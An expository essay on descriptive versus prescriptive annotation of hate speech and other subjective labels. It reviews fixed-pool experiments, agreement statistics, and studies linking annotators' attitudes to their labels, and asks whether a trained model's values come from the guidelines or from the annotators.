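# Same annotators, different instructions: descriptive and prescriptive labeling, and what they show about the source of a model's values

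## Labels, instructions and annotators: the background

Data annotation means labeling text, images or other material so that developers can use it to train or test a model. Annotators read a post, a comment or a chatbot's answer and record a judgment about it. Some projects ask them for their own opinion, and others tell them to apply written rules. A model learns to reproduce the labels it is trained on, so tracing the source of its values requires knowing how much the labels reflect the rules and how much they reflect the annotators themselves. Researchers can test this by drawing annotators from a single pool and changing only their instructions.

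*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test posts for hate speech detectors, including "Artists are parasites to our society." An annotator asked whether she finds this post hateful may well say yes, since it likens a whole class of people to parasites. But HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. The protected groups are based on traits such as age, disability, race, religion, sex and sexual orientation, but not profession, so the post's official label is "non-hateful". The same annotator could honestly say yes when asked for her own view and no when asked to apply the definition, without changing her mind about the post. A model trained on her first answer would flag the post, while one trained on her second would let it through.

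Her instructions are the question she receives, along with any definition and any guidelines (detailed written rules and examples for particular cases). The HateCheck definition settles the post about artists. It helps less with a joke about a protected group, because she still has to decide whether the joke amounts to abuse. HateCheck left humour out of its test posts for a similar reason, and one of the campaigners interviewed for the paper called humour "a value judgment thing". The room for judgment is the share of cases that the instructions leave open.

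### Descriptive and prescriptive labeling

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the two approaches their usual names, descriptive and prescriptive labeling, in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) In descriptive labeling, researchers ask annotators for their own judgment and treat disagreement between them as information. In prescriptive labeling, researchers tell annotators to apply one written standard and treat disagreement as an error, either in the rules or in how someone used them. The terms come from linguistics, where a descriptive grammar records how people speak and a prescriptive one lays down how they should.

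The difference shows in the prompts that Röttger and colleagues wrote for their own experiment. The descriptive prompt was "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and it told annotators to disregard what other people might think. The prescriptive prompt was "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" It came with a link to detailed guidelines and told annotators to disregard their personal feelings. (Agreement was far higher in the group that had the guidelines.)

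The two approaches have different uses. Descriptive labels work like a very detailed opinion survey. They can show that people in different countries disagree about how harmful sexually explicit language is but agree about how harmful it is to support mass murder. This takes many respondents. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite collected toxicity labels from 641 annotators for just 15 examples.

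Prescriptive labels suit an organization that already has a policy and needs a model to apply it. Facebook's moderators, for example, worked from 300 pages of guidelines, as a whistleblower revealed in March 2021. A company in that position doesn't need its annotators' opinions of the policy. Someone still has to decide which belief the policy encodes, and that decision can exclude minority views. But the belief is at least written down, so outsiders can read it and object to it.

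Many datasets fit neither description. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe a longstanding habit of collecting several labels per item, averaging them or taking a majority vote, and blaming disagreement on careless or biased annotators. They object that an annotator whose label is far from the average is biased only in the statistical sense. She may belong to the community that a post attacks and understand the post better than the majority does.

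Röttger and colleagues instead object that such datasets neither survey opinion properly nor apply one standard consistently. They sorted 11 datasets on abusive language from most descriptive to most prescriptive, and some fell in the middle. One of these gave annotators 11 criteria for hate speech, which sounds prescriptive, but one criterion was whether the post used a "problematic" hashtag, and annotators had to decide for themselves what counted as problematic.

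### Two meanings of "descriptive"

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) use "descriptive" in a different sense. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, they compared two ways of finding out whether an item breaks a rule, such as a school dress code or an online forum's comment policy. In the descriptive condition, participants answered yes or no to three questions about an item's features, for example whether a comment contained obscene language, without knowing that a rule was involved. The researchers then applied the rule themselves and counted a violation whenever a participant had reported any of the three features. In the "normative" condition, participants read the rule and said directly whether the item broke it. These participants reported violations less often than the feature answers implied.

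So "descriptive" means "give your own opinion" in one literature and "state which features are present" in the other, and the two senses can directly contradict each other. *Discipline and Label* (2024), a study of how annotation sorts people into social categories, illustrates the approach that constrains annotators' opinions with a client-defined checklist of features, such as insulting language or a named social group. Balagopalan and colleagues also gave a checklist of features to their *descriptive* group.

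Two plainer terms avoid the muddle. A feature label answers whether a stated feature is present. A verdict label answers whether someone has broken a rule. "Descriptive" and "prescriptive" can then keep the sense that Röttger and colleagues gave them. The two distinctions cut across each other, as some possible questions about a single forum comment illustrate:

| | Feature label | Verdict label |
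|---|---|---|
| **Descriptive labeling** | In your own opinion, is the language obscene? | In your own opinion, does the comment break the forum's rule against obscene language? |
| **Prescriptive labeling** | Going by the attached definition, is the language obscene? | Going by the attached guidelines, does the comment break the forum's rule against obscene language? |

Balagopalan and colleagues place both of Röttger's approaches on the feature side because both ask for an assessment of facts, even if subjective ones. This seems right for the wording of the prompts, since "meets the criteria for hate speech" does not mention a violation. But annotators may not read it that way. Most people know that platforms remove hate speech, so some may think they are being asked to judge whether the content breaks a rule.

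### Fixed annotator pools

Comparing finished descriptive and prescriptive datasets can't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the annotators differ too. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, argues that the choice of annotators mostly follows from the choice of approach. A project that wants a range of opinions recruits a diverse group, or people who share an identity with the targets of the abuse. A project with a precise rulebook can hire almost anyone.

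A fixed annotator pool, in which the annotators for every set of instructions come from the same population, removes that problem. There are two ways to arrange one.

In a within-subject design, the same people can label the same items twice, under different instructions. *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, a working paper on experimental method in economics, explains that such a design observes each unit under both conditions, one after the other. Only this design could show our annotator answering yes and then no about the artists. It also tends to need fewer people, because each person serves as her own comparison. Its weakness is that the first round can affect the second. Someone who has just read a definition will still know it when she labels under the next instructions, and someone who remembers her first answer may try to be consistent with it, or may guess what the researchers are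 after.

The alternative is to recruit everyone from one source and randomly assign each person one set of instructions. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, chose this design for 354 US participants who rated news articles for bias, because annotators who saw several definitions could compare them, which would distort the effect being measured. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, recruited 1,013 Americans through one platform, with nearly equal numbers of liberal and conservative men and women. They randomly gave each person one of four guidelines for deciding whether a sentence contains an argument. Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labeled the same 200 posts.

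Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, in both measured and unmeasured ways, but small groups can still differ by chance. Suppose half the people in the source population would call a certain post hateful. In a random group of 20, the share who do so will typically miss 50% by about 11 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points between two such groups on that post is unremarkable even when their instructions are the same. Each person also answers under only one set of instructions, so we can only infer from the groups' behaviour that an individual would have answered differently under other instructions.

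Even when the same people label under different instructions, what they have in mind can change. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, studied how 104 annotators labeled ambiguous hate speech. Part of the treatment was to elicit the annotators' own lived experience, and this led them to justify their labels less by the literal text and more by what they knew from their own lives. The experience they cited was often not the one the researchers had screened them for. So instructions can lead annotators to draw on their background as well as to set it aside, and the demographic form they filled in at recruitment is a rough guide to which part of that background will matter.

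### Measuring agreement

Many of these experiments report how far annotators agree with one another. Raw percentages mislead here, because people who label at random will agree some of the time, and more often when one label is much commoner than the other. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. With two categories, say "hateful" and "non-hateful", it is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

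Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, which is the share of annotator pairs who gave a post the same label, averaged over all posts. $p$ is the share of all labels that are "hateful", and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, when two people both happen to choose "hateful" or both "non-hateful". A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

Suppose three annotators label four posts. All three call the first post hateful, two of them the second, one the third and none the fourth. All three pairs of annotators agree on the first and last posts, and one of the three pairs agrees on each of the middle posts, so $P_o = (1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} + 1)/4 = \tfrac{2}{3}$. Six of the twelve labels are "hateful", so $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Kappa is therefore $(\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2})/(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) = \tfrac{1}{3}$, well below the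 raw agreement of 67%.

The correction lowers the score most when one label is much more common than the other. Raw agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.80 if half the labels are "hateful", but only 0.44 if a tenth of them are. Some studies instead report Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement and can be used with rating scales and with items that have unequal numbers of labels.

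The meaning of a kappa depends on the task. Under descriptive labeling, as Röttger and colleagues point out, it can at best measure how subjective the question is, and a low value doesn't indicate bad work. Under prescriptive labeling, it is a rough check on quality. Kappa also depends heavily on the posts. The HateCheck annotators reached 0.93, but they were trained, and they labeled posts written to be clear-cut. For the later experiment on the two approaches, Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one. Kappas from different sets of posts are therefore hard to compare. Kappa also doesn't show which answer people agreed on, so two groups can each agree perfectly among themselves and still give every post opposite labels.

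### Preference models and the points in dispute

Developers train a preference model, also called a reward model, on people's choices between AI responses so that it can score new responses. They use those scores to shape how an AI system behaves, so people ask whether the values the scores reflect come from the annotators' guidelines, which a company can rewrite, or from the annotators themselves, whom it would have to replace.

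Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from fixed-pool experiments. Some conclude that sufficiently detailed written rules can replace annotators' own opinions, mainly because annotators agree more when given guidelines. Others conclude that opinions persist under instructions, because labels still vary with who the annotators are and what they believe. Still others conclude that the kind of question decides the label, because people are slower to declare a rule broken than to report the features that break it. These views rest on different measurements and could all be partly right. Researchers still dispute whether attitudes, meaning measured beliefs such as political orientation or support for free speech, lose influence as instructions become stricter. They also dispute whether the effects of instructions reach preference models, because the experiments described here collected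 labels on posts, articles and images, not choices between AI responses. And they can reasonably disagree about how much of any difference in labels such experiments can attribute to the guidelines or to the annotators.

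## The view that written rules can replace annotators' own opinions

An annotator's opinion can affect a label only where the instructions leave room for judgment. The HateCheck definition leaves no room for judgment about the post on artists, and guidelines that also cover slurs, jokes and quotations determine the labels for more posts. If the guidelines determine nearly every label, it should hardly matter who does the labeling, and a company that dislikes the values its model has learned can rewrite the guidelines and keep its annotators.

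### An experiment with three prompts

The main evidence for this view comes from Röttger and colleagues. They recruited 60 adults in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. They mixed men and women because they wanted disagreement within each group and assumed that men would disagree about hateful content more with women than with other men.

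They also chose tweets that were likely to divide people. Three annotators on an earlier project had labeled each tweet and had split two to one, with a majority for "hateful" on 100 of the tweets and for "non-hateful" on the other 100. All 60 people in the new experiment labeled the same 200 tweets in the same order. Every prompt began by asking them to imagine coming across the post on social media, and then the prompts diverged:

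| Group | Question | Standard supplied | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opinion** | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | "We want to understand your own opinions"; ignore whether others would find it hateful |
| **Guidelines** | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines, behind a link | "We are trying to collect objective judgments"; ignore your own feelings |
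| **Short definition** | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One sentence: the post is abusive, and its target is a protected group or someone attacked for belonging to one | None |

Pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 73.90% of tweets in the opinion group (Fleiss' kappa 0.20), 72.50% in the short-definition group (kappa 0.15), and 93.72% in the guidelines group (kappa 0.78). If three of 20 annotators dissented on every tweet, pairwise agreement would be about 73%, and with one dissenter it would be 90%. The researchers concluded that detailed guidelines can get annotators to apply a specified belief instead of their own view.

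The short-definition group matters because, without it, the gap could simply reflect the difference between a personal question and an official-sounding one. Its members had the official question and a definition much like HateCheck's, and they still agreed no more than people who were giving their opinions. The definition fixes who the target must be, but it leaves the word "abusive" to the annotator. So the detailed guidelines seem to have done the work. (Ross and colleagues had earlier found that showing annotators a definition did little for their agreement.)

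The tweets that divided the opinion group also didn't differ systematically from those that divided the short-definition group. In his doctoral thesis, *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, Röttger (2023) uses this to argue that neither group was answering at random. People who click at random also agree very little, but they have no reason to disagree about the same tweets as another group. That seems right, but the pattern is weaker evidence for his reading that the short-definition group was giving its opinions. People who sincerely tried to apply the definition would also have disagreed about the tweets where it is hardest to say what counts as abuse. On either reading, the one-sentence definition didn't settle how to label these tweets.

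### What the kappas imply about the labels

Agreement and kappa together also reveal roughly how often each group chose "hateful". Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

$$2p(1-p) = \frac{1 - P_o}{1 - \kappa}$$

where $p$ is again the share of "hateful" labels and $P_o$ the observed agreement. For the opinion group the right-hand side is $(1 - 0.739)/(1 - 0.20) = 0.326$, and solving for $p$ gives about 21%. The equation is symmetrical, so 79% fits equally well. The same steps give 17% (or 83%) for the guidelines group and 20% (or 80%) for the short-definition group.

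These shares are calculated from rounded figures and assume that the published percentages are averages over pairs of annotators. Rounding in the kappas shifts the shares by about half a percentage point at most. The experiment's online repository, *annotation paradigms*, includes the labels from each of the 60 annotators, so a direct count would give the exact shares and show which of the two solutions is right for each group.

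So unless the guidelines reversed the overall verdict, they barely changed how often annotators said "hateful". On the lower values, an average member of the opinion group flagged about 41 of the 200 tweets, and an average member of the guidelines group about 34. The guidelines did change which tweets annotators flagged. If the members of each group had flagged tweets at random, pairs would have agreed on 67% of tweets in the opinion group and 71% in the guidelines group. Actual agreement was 74% in the opinion group, only a little better than chance, and 94% in the guidelines group, whose members mostly flagged the same tweets. A developer who checked only the proportion of flagged tweets would conclude that the guidelines had made almost no difference.

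Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, found a similar jump in agreement with 400 tweets from the same corpus. Two annotators who simply judged whether each tweet was toxic or offensive agreed on 76.5%, while two who applied written criteria agreed on 92.5%. But the annotators differed as well as the instructions. The pair with criteria were both linguistics graduate students whom Hou had trained, while the other pair were a linguistics student and a marketing student.

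Comparing labels across the two pairs is more informative. An annotator with criteria and one without gave the same label to only 66% to 76% of the tweets. The two annotators without criteria agreed with each other somewhat more often, which suggests that the criteria changed the standard. If the criteria had only made people more careful, agreement across the pairs should have been about as high as agreement between the two annotators without criteria. Under Hou's criteria, a tweet is toxic only if it is aggressive and directed at someone else, so a tweet in which someone swears about her own bad luck isn't toxic, however strong the language. An annotator without criteria might well flag it.

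Dataset builders already rely on this effect. For *HateDay* (2024), a dataset meant to represent one day of Twitter, 36 annotators received extensive guidelines and practised on batches of 100 posts until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. The three annotators assigned to each tweet then all gave the same label in 93.4% of cases. This is much less impressive than the similar percentage for the guidelines group, because most tweets on an ordinary day are harmless and people would agree about them under almost any instructions.

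### Rules and vague standards in image labeling

People can agree with each other without following the rules, so it helps to compare their labels with the rules themselves. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) did this in an experiment reported in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, using a distinction between rules and standards from the economic study of law. A speed limit can be a rule (don't drive faster than 55 miles per hour) or a standard (don't drive at excessive speed), which leaves someone to decide what speed is excessive.

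The researchers recruited 307 people through Prolific, an online platform, and showed them 100 photographs of building entrances. Participants labeled each entrance as barrier-free for a wheelchair user or not. Each person received one of three sets of instructions at random, and it stayed on the screen throughout:

- *Standard*: entrances "must be accessible for wheelchair users without help by another person".
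- *Incomplete rules*: there must be no steps, though a small doorstep or curb is acceptable if technically necessary, and any ramp must be safe and easy to use.
- *Full rules*: there must be no steps, a doorstep or curb may be up to 2 cm high (judged by eye), and any ramp must also have a handrail.

Annotators with the full rules labeled 85.6% of the images correctly, compared with 76.8% with the incomplete rules and 74.9% with the standard. (The 14% improvement reported in the paper is relative, and equals about 11 percentage points.) The incomplete rules were hardly better than the standard, much as the short definition of hate speech was no better than asking for opinions. In both experiments, most of the gain came from adding detail to the instructions.

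Laux and colleagues also varied the pay. Half the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 base pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct. Average accuracy was 80.1% with the bonus and 78.2% without it. The difference was statistically significant only under the full rules, where the bonus raised accuracy to 86.7% (the paper's abstract gives 87.5%). People with the bonus also worked more slowly, at 3.14 seconds per image against 2.47, but extra time was associated with higher accuracy only for annotators who had the full rules. This supports the case for written rules, because it suggests that people with vague instructions lacked information (for example, that a ramp needs a handrail) rather than effort.

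The researchers acknowledge that their design favored participants given the full rules, because one of the researchers had used those rules to create the answer key. Some of the "errors" in the other groups may be reasonable differences of opinion. For example, an annotator using the standard could reasonably pass a gentle ramp without a handrail, but this would be counted as an error. The results by type of image are consistent with this. On entrances that were classed as having a barrier in the answer key, accuracy was 60% under the standard and 76% under the full rules, while on barrier-free entrances it was between 86% and 95% in every group.

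The researchers reply that people still made mistakes even when they could see the answer key, that differing interpretations of accessibility aren't desirable, and that they took their rules from German building codes. This only partly supports the claim that rules produce better data, because it depends on accepting those codes as the right answer. But the answer key is the right measure of whether annotators will apply a belief that someone gives them, and about 86% of labels matched it.

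About one label in seven was still wrong, even though the researchers had picked images in which the steps, ramps and handrails were clearly visible. Few people have strong opinions about such features. The experiment shows that annotators can learn something new from rules, which is easier than getting them to label against their convictions.

### Rules that outsiders can challenge

Defenders of written rules also have an argument that doesn't depend on agreement. Röttger and colleagues point out that good guidelines explain how to choose between labels and give examples, so people can review and dispute the belief they contain. Laux and colleagues suggest that without detailed rules, annotators may gradually turn a vague standard into a private rule, for instance that any picture of a bleeding person depicts violence. A model trained on those labels would learn the private rule too, but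 people couldn't review it because it was never written down.

A written definition also splits one large disagreement into several smaller ones. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, list five choices that anyone defining hate speech has to make or knowingly leave open: which groups count as targets, whether socially dominant groups are among them, whether it matters who is speaking, what kind of negative reference is required, and what consequences the speech might have. On their account, saying "They should lock you up!" to a member of a protected group isn't enough to count as hate speech, but adding a slur for that group makes it hate speech because the slur ties the threat to group membership. A critic could accept their treatment of slurs and reject their treatment of dominant groups, which is much harder to do with the pooled opinions of 20 annotators.

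Hou's criteria could be challenged in this way. They were meant partly to stop annotators from marking African American English as offensive, but the scoring table counts one word as aggressive that Hou calls neutral in that dialect earlier in the same paper. Because the table is published, any reader can notice this tension and object to it.

Written rules make a belief possible to challenge, but outsiders can only challenge it if the company publishes the rules. Laux and colleagues describe two sets of rules at Facebook. The public Community Standards required moderators to interpret phrases such as "glorifying violence", while the unpublished Implementation Standards gave explicit directions for handling graphic images. If the detailed document determines the labels, it is the one that outsiders need to read. The public learned of Facebook's 300 pages through a leak.

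### Objections and replies

*Annotators can agree closely without applying the intended belief.* Twenty people might all use the same shortcut, such as calling a tweet hateful whenever it contains a slur. Something in the guidelines condition must have made the annotators agree, since people from the same source agreed so little without it, but they could have agreed on a misreading. Comparing their labels with those of the people who wrote the guidelines would test this, but Röttger and colleagues report only agreement within each group.

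The original labels can't fill the gap. Their majority votes split the 200 tweets evenly between "hateful" and "non-hateful", whereas the agreement figures imply that majority votes in the guidelines group put fewer than 50 tweets in the smaller category. At least 50 tweets must therefore have changed label (again by arithmetic from the published figures). But the earlier annotators worked from a brief definition that depended partly on the tweet author's perceived intent, so a changed label isn't necessarily a mistake. The accuracy results for building entrances answer this objection better, though they come from a less contentious subject.

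*The tweets were a special selection.* People agree more about ordinary posts to begin with, so guidelines have less to add, which is a good reason not to expect a jump in agreement from 0.20 to 0.78 elsewhere. The comparison still holds, because all three groups labeled the same tweets and only one group converged. Opinions can also affect labels most on contested posts, so these posts are a fair test of whether guidelines can displace opinions. The selection was also less extreme than it sounds, because even when 90% of people would give a post the same label, three randomly chosen annotators will split two to one on it about 27% of the time.

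The opinion group and the guidelines group differed in the question they were asked, the standard they were given and the stated aim. The results for the short-definition group suggest that the official question isn't enough by itself. But Röttger and colleagues asked only the guidelines group to make "objective judgments" and set its feelings aside, so the gap between 0.15 and 0.78 reflects the guidelines and this request together. The request seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, since an annotator who is trying hard to be objective still has to decide what "abusive" means. A fourth group with the short definition and the same request would have tested this, and a fifth would have been needed to separate the effect of the guidelines' content from that of their length.

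Researchers may be able to raise agreement by restructuring the question as well as by adding rules. Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, studied comments on Maltese news sites, which ranged from a call to execute Muslim migrants to a complaint that Malta had no room for "these people". They argue that annotators place the threshold for hate speech at different points along this range, so it is better not to ask about "hate speech" at all. In their pilot, a layered scheme without that label appeared to produce higher agreement than a plain choice between "hate speech" and "not hate speech".

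Low agreement in the opinion group may not reflect differences of opinion. *Consistency is Key* (2023) describes experiments on four language tasks in which annotators labeled items again at a later date and sometimes contradicted themselves. Nobody labeled a tweet twice in the three-prompt experiment, so some of the disagreement in the opinion group could come from people who would have answered differently the next day. The guidelines may have made those people more consistent without overriding any belief. The opinion and short-definition groups disagreed about similar tweets, but that doesn't help much to rule this out, because a single person is also likely to waver on ambiguous tweets. The distinction matters for the claim that rules replace opinions, though it may not matter to a company that only wants consistent labels.

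Röttger and colleagues didn't measure the annotators' attitudes. They recorded gender, checked that participants were adults in the UK, and collected no other personal information, so they can't say whether strong supporters of free speech, for example, flagged fewer tweets than other people in any of the groups.

The agreement figures limit how much attitudes could have divided the guidelines group. If all of its disagreement came from tweets on which it split ten against ten along the lines of some attitude, its overall agreement would allow at most 24 such tweets out of 200. The same calculation allows 99 in the opinion group. So whatever the annotators believed, their differences had far less effect on the labels once they had the guidelines. Still, 24 tweets are 12% of the total, and they could be the ones that users and regulators care about most.

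This fits the claim that written rules reduce the influence of annotators' opinions better than the claim that they eliminate it. Khurana and colleagues think a clear definition can confine subjectivity to borderline cases but can't remove it, and note that even courts struggle to interpret hate speech law predictably. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines have gaps, which annotators must fill with their own judgment, and that implicit biases may persist even where the guidance is explicit. An opinion that all 20 annotators shared would be even harder to detect, because it wouldn't cause the disagreement that kappa measures.

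## The view that annotators' opinions persist under instructions

Röttger's annotators came close to agreement when they had detailed guidelines, but a one-sentence definition did not improve agreement. Some researchers conclude that annotators' own views influence their labels whatever instructions they receive.

The weaker version of this claim is that opinions affect labels where the instructions leave room for judgment, and few defenders of written rules would deny it. The stronger version is that opinions affect labels under any instructions, because an annotator has to interpret a post before she can apply a rule to it. If she mistakes banter between friends for hostility, she will choose the wrong label even when the rule against hostility is perfectly clear. Most of the evidence supports the weaker version, and how far it supports the stronger one depends on how much each experiment's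 instructions left to the annotators' judgment.

### A definition above every tweet

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested whether a definition of hate speech changes how people label German tweets about the refugee crisis. They found the tweets through hashtags such as #RefugeesNotWelcome and showed 20 of them, in random order, to 56 people. Of these people, 25 were chosen at random to see Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. The rule forbade promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, on the basis of traits such as race, religion or disability. The other 31 people saw no definition.

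Everyone answered three questions about each tweet: whether it was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. For the first question, one group went by the definition and the other by personal opinion.

| | Definition shown | No definition | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Yes, hate speech"** | 32.6% | 40.3% | .26 |
| **"Yes, ban it"** | 32.6% | 17.6% | .01 |
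| **Mean offensiveness** | 3.49 | 3.42 | .55 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the definition had no effect. By that measure, only the answers about banning clearly differed between the groups. In the group with the definition, people's answers to the first two questions differed in only 18 of 500 cases. In the other group, at least 22.7% of all answers must have combined "hate speech" with "don't ban it", since the share who answered "hate speech" was larger than the share who answered "ban it" by that amount.

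Ross and colleagues think that participants partly brought their own opinions into line with the definition. A simpler explanation is that participants kept their private opinions and inferred their answer to the second question from the definition. The definition was a list of things that Twitter doesn't allow, so anyone who decided that a tweet fell under it had more or less decided that Twitter should remove it. The offensiveness ratings, which are the most personal of the three, barely differed between the groups, which fits this explanation better.

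Agreement was very low. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from .18 to .29 across the groups and questions, and the definition didn't consistently raise it. Krippendorff recommends at least .80, or .66 where some uncertainty is acceptable.

Both groups also picked out the same tweets. Ross and colleagues calculated the share of each group that called each tweet hate speech, and the two sets of shares had a correlation of .895. To see how high that is, suppose both groups had received identical instructions. Their shares still wouldn't match perfectly, because each one comes from a few dozen people who agree very little. The reliability of an average over $k$ annotators is roughly

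$$R_k = \frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

and the expected correlation between the two groups is $\sqrt{R_{25} \times R_{31}}$. With alpha between .18 and .29, this comes to between .86 and .92. The actual figure falls in the middle of that range, so the definition had no detectable effect on which tweets people found more hateful than others. (With only 20 tweets, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation still runs from about .75 to .96, so some reshuffling is possible. And in groups this small, the gap of eight percentage points in "hate speech" answers could be a real effect that the experiment was unable to confirm.)

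This is good evidence that people can have a short definition in front of them the whole time and still label according to the notion of hate speech they already had. It is weaker evidence that their political views were the reason. The researchers asked participants about their political orientation, migration background and position on refugees, but the paper doesn't relate any of these to the labels.

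Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, attribute the low agreement to the realignment with the definition. That can't be right, because agreement was just as low without a definition. Ross and colleagues concluded, as a defender of written rules would, that annotators need clear-cut criteria.

### Attitudes when the question invites them

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, connected annotators' labels to their beliefs. They measured seven attitudes: support for people's freedom to say offensive things, the belief that hate speech harms its targets, racist beliefs, traditionalism, language purism (the belief that there is a correct way to use English), empathy and altruism. For racist beliefs they used an established questionnaire, the Modern Racism Scale, on which people rate, for example, how far they agree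 that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States.

In the larger of their two studies, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. Some later papers wrongly give the number of posts as 12, but the original paper prints all 15.

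The main question was "How toxic/hateful/disrespectful or offensive does this post seem to you?" A second asked how offensive the post could seem to anyone, and the researchers averaged the two answers into one offensiveness score because they were highly correlated. A third asked, "In your opinion, how racist is this post?" The researchers deliberately left toxicity undefined. This is purely descriptive labeling, so the results show how annotators' attitudes affect their ratings when the instructions invite opinions. They don't show how the same people would have rated the posts if given rules to follow.

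Each correlation below is between an attitude and annotators' average ratings of the five posts of one kind. "None" means the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

| Attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racist beliefs** | −0.57 | 0.09 | none |
| **Hate speech is harmful** | 0.53 | none | none |
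| **Freedom of offensive speech** | −0.47 | none | none |
| **Altruism** | 0.44 | none | none |
| **Conservative politics** | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| **Empathy** | 0.29 | none | none |
| **Traditionalism** | −0.24 | none | 0.25 |
| **Language purism** | −0.17 | none | 0.11 |

A correlation of −0.57 is large for research of this kind. It means that racist beliefs statistically account for about a third of the variation in annotators' ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, but for less than 1% of the variation in their ratings of posts in African American English.

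The direction of the correlation also changes with the type of post. Conservative and traditionalist annotators were more lenient than others about anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing. A developer therefore couldn't remove the influence of politics by adjusting each annotator's scores for general harshness or leniency.

Two things limit what the largest figures show. The attitudes overlap heavily (racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.70 with conservative politics and −0.71 with the belief that hate speech is harmful), so the study can't show which of them affected the labels. The racism questionnaire also resembles some of the posts. According to one post, anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", which is close to the questionnaire's statement that discrimination is no longer a problem. People who agree with the statement probably agree with the post too, and few people find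 their own opinions racist. Opinion certainly affects the labels here, but the effect should be smaller for posts that don't state a view covered by the questionnaire.

The second study was more like an ordinary labeling project, with 571 posts from existing datasets, 173 annotators, six ratings per post and a single question for each attitude. Annotators with racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a coefficient of −0.19) and less offensive (−0.13). These coefficients come from a different statistical model, so they aren't directly comparable with the correlations in the table.

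Politics mattered more for ratings of African American English here than in the first study. Conservatives rated these posts as more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21). Strong supporters of free speech also rated them as more racist (0.22), although they tended to rate anti-Black posts as *less* racist. That is odd if people apply the principle of free speech to all speech alike. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how they rated African American English in either study.

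Sap and colleagues also compared their annotators' ratings with scores from PerspectiveAPI, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, the detector's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .056), and the researchers call this analysis a pilot. The detector's scores resembled one group's ratings more closely, but this doesn't show that people like them trained the detector.

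### Stereotypes under a shared definition

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) measured attitudes among annotators who all had the same definition of hate speech. It described hate speech as language that intends to attack the dignity of a group, by inciting violence or hatred. Participants had to confirm that they understood the definition before they could continue.

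The final sample was 857 American adults, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. They first rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and liberals, on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. Then they labeled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. The researchers chose posts on which expert annotators had disagreed.

Annotators found more hate speech in posts about groups they considered intelligent, which was the study's measure of competence. For each extra point they gave a group on the eight-point scale, they applied 3% more hate labels to posts about it. Perceived warmth made no significant difference. The odds that annotators disagreed with one another about a post fell by about 25% with each extra point of competence they gave the group.

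This is better evidence for the bolder claim than anything in *Annotators with Attitudes*, because the definition doesn't make the target's intelligence relevant. If intelligence predicts the labels, something other than the definition must be influencing them. But the effect is small. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would raise the number of hate labels by about 23%, which is little more than one extra label at most with seven posts per group. Rating the groups first may also have made annotators think of stereotypes. Every annotator had the definition, so the study can't show whether it had already weakened the influence of stereotypes. The definition's phrase "attack the dignity" also leaves much to the annotator's judgment, and the study can't show whether fuller guidelines would have weakened the influence of stereotypes further.

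### Telling annotators who is probably speaking

An annotator's assumptions about the author can affect a label as much as her opinions about speech. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, began with two large collections of tweets in which annotators had more often applied the labels "offensive" or "abusive" to African American English. A model trained on one of these collections then flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. ("Inoffensive" here means that the dataset's own annotators had passed them.)

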